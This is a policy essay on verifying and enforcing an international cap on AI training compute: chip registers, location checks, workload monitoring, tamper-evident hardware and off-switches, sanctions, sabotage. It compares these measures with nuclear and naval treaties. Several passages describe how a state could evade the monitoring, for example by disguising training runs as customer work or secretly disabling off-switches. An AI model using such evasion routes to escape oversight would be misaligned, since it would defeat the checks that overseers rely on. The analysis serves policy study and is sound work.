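For a state, the calculation should include every chip on its territory, because a government that abandoned the treaty could take over its companies' data centres. A shortage of electricity might not hold the government back for long. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* finds that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply a 7.4-gigawatt cluster in the United States, with generators costing about $8 billion. With as many chips per gigawatt as today's largest sites, the cluster would hold the equivalent of roughly 11 million H100s and could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in under three days. The government would need the chips, but its companies could lawfully own them under a two-tier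 regime.

The authority could guarantee a year's warning only by keeping each state below about 79,000 H100s, a twentieth of the capacity of the largest known data centre. That limit would shut down most of the industry the lower tier is supposed to protect. The alternative is to let developers keep their chips and monitor them closely enough to notice an illegal run well before it ends. Both options require rules about chips as well as a cap on training.

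Scher and colleagues considered the same problem for the MIRI agreement. They write that if governments decommissioned the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the rules might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose instead to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

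### Finding the chips

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because an agency could register each one before it left the factory, and few factories make them. To trace existing chips, Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records and mandatory reporting with intelligence work, measurements of electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

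They reject a voluntary register because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also reject the idea that old chips will stop mattering as new ones outnumber them. What a hidden project can train depends on how many chips it has, not on their share of the world's total.

A register of chip owners would miss some of the most important developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The register would have to record who rents each group of chips, and the cloud companies would have to keep it up to date.

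The next step is to move the chips to declared sites, as the MIRI agreement requires for any group with more computing power than 16 H100s. A two-tier regime with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP could be much less strict about small clusters, since even 8,000 H100s would take ten years to reach it. But a hundred such clusters working together would take only about five weeks. The authority could therefore exempt a university's cluster from constant monitoring but would still want it on the register.

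*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start visiting declared sites immediately if the host country let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes visits as effective but too expensive to make routinely. Inspectors could also direct a video tour from abroad, but a dishonest owner could stage it or fake it with AI.

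IAPS describes another check that measures how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal's round trip takes no longer than that, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The check can show that a chip is still roughly where it should be, but not what it is being used for.

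Some sites would be harder to inspect than others. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI inside mobile devices such as weapons. A cap on training avoids many of these obstacles because inspectors can check data centres instead of weapons. But armies have data centres too, and exempting those would exclude the sites that other countries most wanted to inspect.

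### Checking what the chips are doing

Limiting the connections between chips could make illegal training harder. Chips that train a large model together have to share updates to its weights, usually every few seconds. A full update for a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte, at one byte per weight. If each rack of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, sharing one update would take more than a day, while ordinary text answers would pass easily. Newer training methods share updates less often and compress them, so the limit might only slow an illegal run.

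Restricting the connections in data centres would also hinder legal training. A two-tier regime could restrict them in data centres that only serve customers and leave them intact in a smaller number of declared training sites. Inspectors could then concentrate on counting FLOP at those sites.

Inspectors could also repeat a random sample of a data centre's work and compare the results. If they repeated one calculation in every thousand, a company that passed off 5,000 calculations from a training run as answers to customers would have less than a 1 per cent chance of escaping notice. But whoever repeats the work may see the company's methods and its customers' private questions. Cryptographic proofs could in principle avoid this, but they take far more computing power than the work they check, so inspectors could ask for them only occasionally.

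Special hardware could check compliance with the cap without showing inspectors the company's secrets. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes attaching a small processor to each AI chip, inside a sealed case that shows any tampering. The processor would check the chip's work against agreed rules, and the processors on many chips could together count the FLOP in a training run. If the designs were public, each country could check them for hidden ways to spy on it. The processor would accept new rules only if enough of the agreed parties approved them, which would suit a cap that changes every year.

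A chip case that only records tampering is enough to catch a state that wants to cheat in secret, but a state that no longer cared about being caught could break it open and keep using the chip. To prevent this, the case would have to permanently disable the chip before anyone could get around the rules.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build such hardware into all the leading chips, and that older chips would remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers began today, chips with the hardware would replace older ones at the frontier between mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding separate devices to existing chips would be quicker but easier to undo. Changing the chips' built-in software would be quicker still, but would rely on the security the chips already have.

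| Measure | What inspectors learn | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Who received each chip | Possible now if the producing countries agree |
| Search for existing chips | Where most of them are | Possible now, but incomplete |
| Visits to declared sites | Whether the registered chips are there | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Location by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term, but chips have to support it |
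| Monitoring of workloads | Whether chips are training a model | One to two years, by Plan A's estimate |
| Built-in counting hardware | How many FLOP a run used | 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start |

Plan A's estimate for monitoring comes from a post on Astral Codex Ten by Alexander, who has recommended grants to organisations working on monitoring. It may not be ready on time, because IFP, an American think tank, is still urging the government and industry to build test equipment and a first fully verifiable data centre. A regime that began in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on registers and people. With a million chips, a company could finish an illegal run between monthly visits, so inspectors would have to stay on site.

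### Hidden projects

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It assumes that China would use the other 1.5 per cent to train the most dangerous military AI it could, and calculates that this project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

The decade that a hidden project would need to reach an intelligence explosion is much less reassuring for a cap, because the project could break the cap while still many years from overtaking anybody. In the scenario, it has chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, which could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. An intelligence explosion would take so much longer because the project would have far fewer chips than legal developers for the experiments that lead to better AI.

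A project with so few chips is little threat to the joint lab's lead, unless it steals the lab's models. But if models just above the cap can help make a biological weapon, a hidden project could train such a model before inspectors knew any chips were missing.

Plan A's public research would also help a hidden project. Such a project could learn less from a joint lab that kept its methods secret, so it might take even longer to catch up.

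The estimates about hidden projects are shaky. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team had different intuitions about such projects and remains substantially uncertain, and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably don't exist yet, but that states may build them as they recognise how much AI matters to their power. An early agreement would therefore have fewer secret facilities to detect.

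### Loss of benefits

The mildest answer to a breach is to stop sharing benefits with the country responsible. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a country that trained above the cap without permission would lose its good standing and the benefits that come with it. This threat could deter a country like Brazil or Switzerland, which would gain much more from the joint lab than from a single model of its own.

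A great power would weigh the same losses against what it expected to gain. If its leaders believed that one illegal training run would give them a lasting military advantage, they would be unlikely to give up that advantage for a share of the profits. They might also expect other countries to resume trade once their own country had a powerful model to sell.

The United States would be even less likely to face enforcement under this draft. Enforcement needs two-thirds of the vote, so the United States could block any action against itself, however serious its breach of the cap.

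### Denial of chips

Other countries could also refuse to sell chips to a state that broke the rules. The United States has tried this against China since October 2022, though for its own strategic reasons and not to enforce a treaty. Chinese companies got around the controls partly by renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The Commerce Department's BIS (2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop this.

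Under the interim final rule summarised in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China. The rule counts linked data centres as one and applies even if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

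The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is around 750 H100s. A cluster that size would take more than a century to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. Governments can evidently write a strict limit on chips into law, though this one depends on suppliers knowing who their customers are.

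The first reports suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes them as under pressure from both the government and their American competitors. According to The Business Times, Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, and the rule could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot also forecasts slower releases, assuming that it loses all its overseas computing power.

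This is weak evidence about the rule itself. Unnamed people made the forecasts a week after the rule took effect, and existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Z.AI's model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, Z.AI released a model with 750 billion weights and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If so, better methods are making up for some of the missing chips.

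The longer record is mixed too. After four years of export controls, the best Chinese model was about three months behind the best publicly available American one. But the controls had gaps, and American policy kept changing. The government introduced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced in May that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. Forethought's Davidson notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the government to remove export controls on its chips. A treaty that punished violators by denying them chips would face the same lobbying from every company that wanted to sell to them.

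Even denying a prepared state all new chips would come too late to stop it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that its existing chips would stay useful at the frontier for about three or four years, and with a million of them it would need a month to reach the cap. China can also make some advanced chips itself. Denial works much better against a state with only a few thousand chips, because it would need years to reach the cap with them and could not buy more.

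Threatening to deny a state chips also deters it only if it has something to lose. China already has limited access to American chips, so a threat to cut it off is weaker than it would be if a treaty had first given it full access. Supplying the chips would strengthen the threat, but it would also shorten China's breakout time.

### Shared off-switches

An off-switch could work fast enough to stop an illegal run. Under Plan A, American chips would run only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need the same from the United States. The messages would have to expire well before an illegal run could finish. If each message lasted a week, a million H100s could perform at most 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP after China stopped sending messages, about a quarter of what a new run would need to reach MacAskill's cap. If each lasted a day, the chips could perform less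 than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This works only if the owner cannot remove the switch, and Davidson warns that a state might disable it in secret before breaking the agreement. The sealed hardware that Petrie and Aarne describe is meant to prevent such tampering, but it doesn't exist yet. The state that designs a chip also knows the most about its weaknesses, which would worry everyone who relied on a switch in an American chip.

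A great power would have to trust its rival not to use the switch for anything except enforcing the cap. By the 2030s, hospitals, banks and factories might depend on capped developers' models. If China could turn off the chips running those models, it could threaten to do so in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. An international board could control the switch instead and require several members to agree before using it. That would make blackmail less likely, but a state that broke the cap would need only a few allies on the board to delay the decision for a month.

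### Sabotage and force

If nothing else worked, states could try to destroy the project. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, then let countries use other means to disrupt the development of superintelligence. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would allow a state to intervene alone in extreme cases. Supporters of "mutual assured AI malfunction", a doctrine modelled on nuclear deterrence, expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate through AI. Those rivals might secretly corrupt a training run or, at worst, bomb the data centre.

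A threat to bomb an illegal data centre is believable against a state without nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. But bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a nuclear war, and a government would take that risk only if it thought the illegal model was about as dangerous as the war.

Plan A would keep each country's data centres within the other's reach to make the threat to destroy them credible. Besides the fear of retaliation, Davidson sees practical obstacles to carrying it out. A country that noticed a breach would have to act within days, before the cheat copied its new model and methods to somewhere safe. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and most of its automated industry, which could otherwise soon replace the data centres.

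China would have an extra reason to hold back. Davidson calculates that under Plan A it would have about half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Each country would also store some chips out of the other's reach, and China would have only a tenth as many of these as the United States. If both sides destroyed everything they could reach, China would fall much further behind.

Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically when they detected a violation, so that nobody could hesitate. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would destroy much of two economies. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that making data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily make the situation stable. Each side would know that whoever struck first could do more damage.

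Sabotage is more plausible than bombing because a government can deny it and stop at any point. Sabotage might delay a training run by a few weeks, which could be enough time for other members to agree on a stronger response. But a great power that expected sabotage would guard its next run better, and would have a reason to work faster and in secret.

These measures could discourage a great power from breaking the cap, but they would not reliably stop one that had decided to. A government would expect to gain little from cheating if it believed that inspectors would notice within days, its imported chips would stop working within a week, and its rivals would immediately resume their own development. The threat that rivals would resume development is credible because they would be acting in their own interest, but carrying it out would end the regime.

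### When the host seizes the joint lab

The country that hosts the joint lab already has models above the cap on its territory, so it could gain control of one without building its own. It could send in soldiers, take over the computers and order the staff to keep working. Other members would notice this at once, but a secret breach could go on for much longer. The host's security agencies might copy the weights while guarding them, or make the lab's engineers run extra jobs for the army.

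Inspectors would not detect misuse of the international lab by counting its chips, because the lab is allowed to have them. Members would need their own staff inside the lab, with access to the records of every computing job and the right to report to their governments without the host's permission.

Of the designs with an American host, MacAskill's protects the other members best, with kill switches, divided computing power and encrypted weights. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could use the weights, so the United States would need five partners, and the other eight could continue without it.

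A model is most vulnerable while it is in use. If soldiers captured the computers running it, the encryption would help only if the machines had already erased their keys. Members could reduce the risk by running the strongest models only outside the United States, although the host country could then seize them.

Keeping half the project's computing power abroad might not be much protection either, because the United States could add its own companies' chips to the half it had seized. The remaining members would have the models but far fewer chips to develop them. They could refuse to supply chipmaking machines and memory, but as with China, this would take years to take full effect.

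A small neutral host such as Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC, would be much easier to deter because it has few chips of its own and depends heavily on trade. But it also couldn't defend the lab against a great power, so members would have to promise to protect it and be willing to fight if one attacked. Friedman points out that host governments have their own interests and would bargain over security guarantees, technology and exemptions from the rules. The host could demand a lot, since it would be housing the most valuable laboratory in the world and would be a target in any war over it.

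## Nuclear precedents: the Acheson-Lilienthal plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 American officials drew up a plan for nuclear energy that closely resembles a two-tier AI regime. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have had the sole right to carry out dangerous nuclear activities, while governments, companies and universities pursued the safe ones. The plan never took effect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which most countries eventually joined, also has two tiers, but its upper tier consists of five rival states instead of a joint body.

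Five consultants wrote the 1946 plan, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in about seven weeks for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company. Their physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory.

### Safe and dangerous activities

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) called an activity dangerous if it helped solve any of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. It also called a plant dangerous if "subtle alterations" would let it help with any of these. Under the plan, therefore, only the Authority could mine uranium, enrich it (raise its share of uranium-235), make plutonium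 or do research on atomic explosives.

Everyone else could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and do any nuclear research that didn't involve explosives. These activities were safe because they were "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons", whatever the operator intended. A cap on training compute doesn't similarly guarantee that AI development below the cap is safe.

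The consultants would let nations run nuclear power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had mixed with other material so that it would not work in a bomb by any known method. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one station would need two or three years to make a few weapons. But the Authority would have to produce this fuel in its own dangerous reactors, which would generate about as much power as the safe ones, so an international monopoly would supply about half of all nuclear electricity.

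*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. A joint lab would make a similar mistake if it relied on trained refusals to make a model's weights safe to release.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* rejected giving the Authority control of everything, though this would have avoided having to draw a line between its work and everyone else's. The consultants thought such a monopoly would be "hard to live under" and would disrupt American industry, perhaps enough to lose the plan its political support. They also hoped that contact with outside experts would keep the Authority from becoming bureaucratic and inbred. Both arguments apply to AI, and both can be made without estimating how much innovation a monopoly would prevent.

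### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

The consultants unanimously gave up their first idea, which was to ban bombs, let countries run their own mines and reactors, and send inspectors to check. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have to discover what a government intended. A single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. Inspectors would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. The consultants thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone.

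If no one but the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants thought this alone would reduce the problem to a manageable size.

A two-tier AI regime would lack this clear signal if capped developers could own large clusters. To copy the 1946 plan, the joint lab would have to own the world's large data centres and lease computing time to everyone else. Of the AI designs, only the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy comes close.

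The consultants also wanted the Authority to run dangerous plants so that it would understand them. Inspectors cannot search intelligently for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on. The Authority would therefore do its own research, even on explosives, and try to be the first to learn of every new method. It would also attract better staff than an agency that only looked for cheating. This is a good argument for a joint AI lab, which would be more likely than an agency that only inspects to recognise an unfamiliar way of training a model.

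None of this would stop a government from seizing the Authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not expect international guards to prevent it. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have similar facilities. MacAskill's plan to put half of the joint lab's computing power outside the United States follows the same logic.

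### A line that would not stay fixed

The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move in both directions as knowledge advanced, and wrote that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to keep re-examining that line. They wanted the Authority's charter to settle the clear cases. They left open whether the member states, a United Nations body such as the Security Council, or the Authority's own administrators should decide the doubtful ones. They also asked how to take a safe activity back from nations if a discovery made it dangerous, but did not answer this.

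Nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and the consultants thought a system based on that fact could last for a decade or two. They doubted that people could reproduce on Earth the fusion reactions that power the sun, but in 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion. Control of uranium would have covered this weapon too, because a hydrogen bomb needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off.

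### Baruch's changes and the plan's defeat

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to negotiate at the United Nations. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change to the plan. The consultants had left out punishments because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months.

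Zaidi and Dafoe identify other important changes, including a larger role for private companies in mining and refining. Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have let the United States learn how much uranium its rival had and abandon the plan before giving up anything important. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

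Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs at the time. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a device to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

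On 30 December the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), who covered the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune*, called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. Gromyko even agreed that the inspection bodies could make routine decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

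The dispute over the veto was probably not decisive, because the only real way to punish a great power was to go to war with it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced more than enough other obstacles to defeat it. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko concluded 40 years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials wanted atomic bombs to make up for their smaller army in Europe, and expected their monopoly to last many years, though the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have revealed more than the Soviet government could accept.

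The failure shows how hard it is to get rivals to agree to such a regime. The boundary between safe and dangerous activities was never tried, so nobody knows whether it would have held.

### The bargain of 1968

Countries went on to build national nuclear programmes under international inspection, which was roughly the arrangement the consultants had rejected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, both promotes and inspects nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968 and in force from 1970, legally required most countries to accept those inspections.

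The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state, however advanced its technology. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join as a nuclear-weapon state only if the members amended the treaty.

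Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-weapon states promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology and can expect help in developing it. The weapon states promise not to help anyone else get weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for disarmament and does not require the weapon states to open their military sites to inspectors.

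Safeguards are mostly accounting. Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors check the reports with measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and designs its inspections to detect if that much goes missing.

Any member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but it doesn't need their permission. In an AI treaty, three months would be long enough for a state with about 320,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

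The Non-Proliferation Treaty is useful mainly as evidence of whether states that accept a lower status will keep to that status. It is a poor guide to how a joint lab would behave, because the five nuclear-weapon states compete with one another. The Soviet Union, for example, more than tripled its arsenal in the treaty's first 16 years. None of the five could slow down without worrying about the others, which is the problem a joint lab is supposed to solve.

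### How well the two classes held

Five states have built nuclear weapons outside the treaty or after announcing that they were leaving it.

| State | Relation to the treaty | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Never joined | Probably since about 1967, though it has never confirmed this |
| India | Never joined | First test in 1974 |
| South Africa | Joined in 1991 | Built six, then dismantled them before joining |
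| Pakistan | Never joined | First tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | First test in 2006 |

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and so did Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, four more than the treaty recognises, while more than 180 countries are in the lower tier.

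Some non-nuclear states have cheated on the treaty. North Korea did much of its work on a bomb before it announced its withdrawal. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly in uninspected buildings at a site that the IAEA visited regularly, and inspectors discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya admitted to a secret programme in 2003 and gave it up. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites.

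Even so, the record is much better than the Acheson-Lilienthal report would have suggested in 1946. The report described the chances of safety as "hopeless" if nations carried out the dangerous activities themselves, but several of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states have enriched uranium for decades without building a bomb.

### Whether the treaty restrained anyone

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Six states, counting Israel, acquired them in the 25 years before the treaty took effect, and four have done so in the 56 years since. The rate fell from about one new nuclear state every four years to one every 14.

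The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have nuclear weapons. Countries that did not want a bomb were the most willing to sign, so simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect. The United States also protected allies that could have built weapons, such as Japan and West Germany, and put pressure on those that tried. Taiwan was already bound by the treaty when American pressure stopped its secret weapons work in the 1970s, and again in 1988. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975, also under American pressure, while pursuing a weapons programme. Argentina and Brazil ended their nuclear rivalry and began inspecting each other in the early 1990s, years before either joined the treaty.

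In these cases alliances, threats and better relations between neighbours seem to have mattered more than the treaty, though the treaty probably made all three more effective. It gave inspectors a legal right to enter, so refusing them drew attention. It also let each country give up the bomb knowing that most of its neighbours had accepted the same duty. An AI cap would probably need similar support from alliances and outside pressure, because a signature alone would not stop a government that badly wanted a stronger model.

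### The dispute over disarmament

Many states without nuclear weapons complain that they have kept their side of the bargain while the weapon states have not. The weapon states can point out that the world has about 12,000 warheads, down from about 70,000 in 1986. Critics reply that all five weapon states are modernising their weapons, that China's arsenal is growing quickly, and that no treaty has limited the American and Russian arsenals since New START expired.

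The states without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage in 1995, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which the members had to decide whether to extend it. In return for the extension, the states without nuclear weapons received mostly political, non-binding promises on disarmament and on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

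Exceptions cause resentment too. In 2008 the main group of countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from its usual rules. India can now buy foreign reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs, so it gets much of what treaty members receive for giving up nuclear weapons.

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it and try to agree on a final document. In May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the conference deadlocked over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also each deadlocked over a single regional issue. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, although Iran belonged to the treaty and Israel did not. Andrei Belousov, the head of Russia's delegation, partly blamed Israeli and American actions for the failure, according to *Уже в течение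 первых недель выявились острые, а порой неразрешимые противоречия* (Chernenko, 2026).

Goodman argues that review conferences cannot ignore regional issues but should not focus on them. But the disputes go well beyond Iran. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

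The treaty remains in force without a final document because its basic rules don't depend on one. This kind of deadlock would do more damage to an AI regime. If its members failed to agree on a new cap at three reviews in a row, held five years apart, the old cap would have stopped working long before the third review.

### Counting material and controlling methods

Nuclear safeguards depend on a scarce material. Even with a perfect bomb design, a country cannot build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The Acheson-Lilienthal report notes that controlling atomic energy would be "vastly more difficult" if people could get it from clay or iron.

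AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but counting them is a weaker way to detect violations. Missing plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the inventory, but a chip used for an illegal training run is still there to be counted afterwards. Counting is even less useful for weights and methods, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

The number of chips needed for a dangerous model also keeps falling. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run that needs a million H100s for a month today would need about 17 for a month in ten years. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has fallen far less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and modern designs still need a few. Controlling chips therefore starts out like controlling uranium but gets harder as fewer chips are needed.

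### Slow and fast technical change

Improvements in nuclear technology weakened the controls. In 1946 enriching uranium took enormous plants and a huge amount of electricity. The consultants thought this would probably always be true, but warned that it was "not a law of nature". By the 1970s centrifuges could do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity, in buildings much easier to hide. A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

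A fiftyfold saving over 30 years is about 14 per cent a year, while even the low end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic efficiency is a doubling every year. AI inspectors would therefore have much less time to correct their mistakes. The IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after the Gulf War exposed the need for it. If AI methods improve threefold a year, a given amount of compute would yield about 700 times as much capability after a six-year delay.

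### Permanent and temporary inequality

The 1946 plan would eventually have treated all countries alike, with none owning atomic bombs or the plants to make them. But during the transition, the United States would have kept its advantage, and the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its secrets early. The Soviet government had little reason to believe that the later stages would ever come.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided countries into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states, based on whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a cutoff date that had already passed. It left ending this inequality to future negotiations. Most countries accepted the arrangement, but many still resent it. Accepting a lower tier in AI might be harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at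 which more powerful AI would stop being an advantage.

A joint lab could reduce the resentment, because a country whose own developers were capped could still own part of the lab. How much this helped would depend on how votes were divided. If the United States controlled the lab, a small shareholder would have much less say than a non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty might expect from a truly joint body.

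The cap could also expire unless the members renewed it periodically, such as every five years. Countries in the lower tier would then keep the leverage that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, and the joint lab would have to keep its promises to win their votes. But if the members failed to agree in time, the cap would end even if the models it was meant to prevent were still dangerous.

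## Precedents with a numerical limit: warships, uranium enrichment and smallpox virus

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan sorted activities by kind, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty sorted states. Other agreements have set numerical limits, as a compute cap would. The main naval powers limited the tonnage of their warships in 1922, Iran accepted limits on uranium enrichment in 2015, and the World Health Organization (WHO) limits how much of the smallpox virus's genome most institutions may hold.

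| | How negotiators chose the number | Who could change it | Where competition went | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warships | From the fleets that countries already had | All parties together, or in some cases one alone | Cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers | Japan's withdrawal |
| Uranium enrichment | By working back from a breakout time of a year | All parties together | Better centrifuges | American withdrawal, then Iranian breaches and war |
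| Smallpox virus | As a small fraction of the genome | WHO, on expert advice | Making related viruses from purchased DNA | Cheap DNA synthesis |

### Limits on battleships

The United States, Britain and Japan came out of the First World War with costly battleship programmes that none of them wanted to stop alone. Together with France and Italy, they signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), mainly restricted capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that were over 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. It limited each capital ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and set a total limit for each country's fleet.

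| | Total allowed (tons) | Ships kept or nearly finished (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 525,850 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 558,950 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 |
| France | 175,000 | 217,700 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 179,900 |

(The British figure includes two ships that Britain had yet to build.)

For most of the five, the limit was close to the fleet they were going to keep anyway. The negotiators haggled over individual ships, as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) describes, and did not try to work out how many battleships would make a war less likely. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, so the Americans were allowed to finish two ships and the British were allowed to build two.

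Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one because the Americans would have to shrink theirs too, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The five powers also agreed, with some exceptions, not to start building new capital ships for ten years.

### Competition below and beside the limit

The treaty limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. The limit was so high largely because Britain already owned cruisers of nearly that size and wanted to keep them. Navies then built cruisers as close to the maximum as they could. Pen & Sword's summary of its naval history *Warships After London* describes a competition in these "treaty cruisers" and in long-range submarines. France and Japan in particular used them to make up for having fewer battleships.

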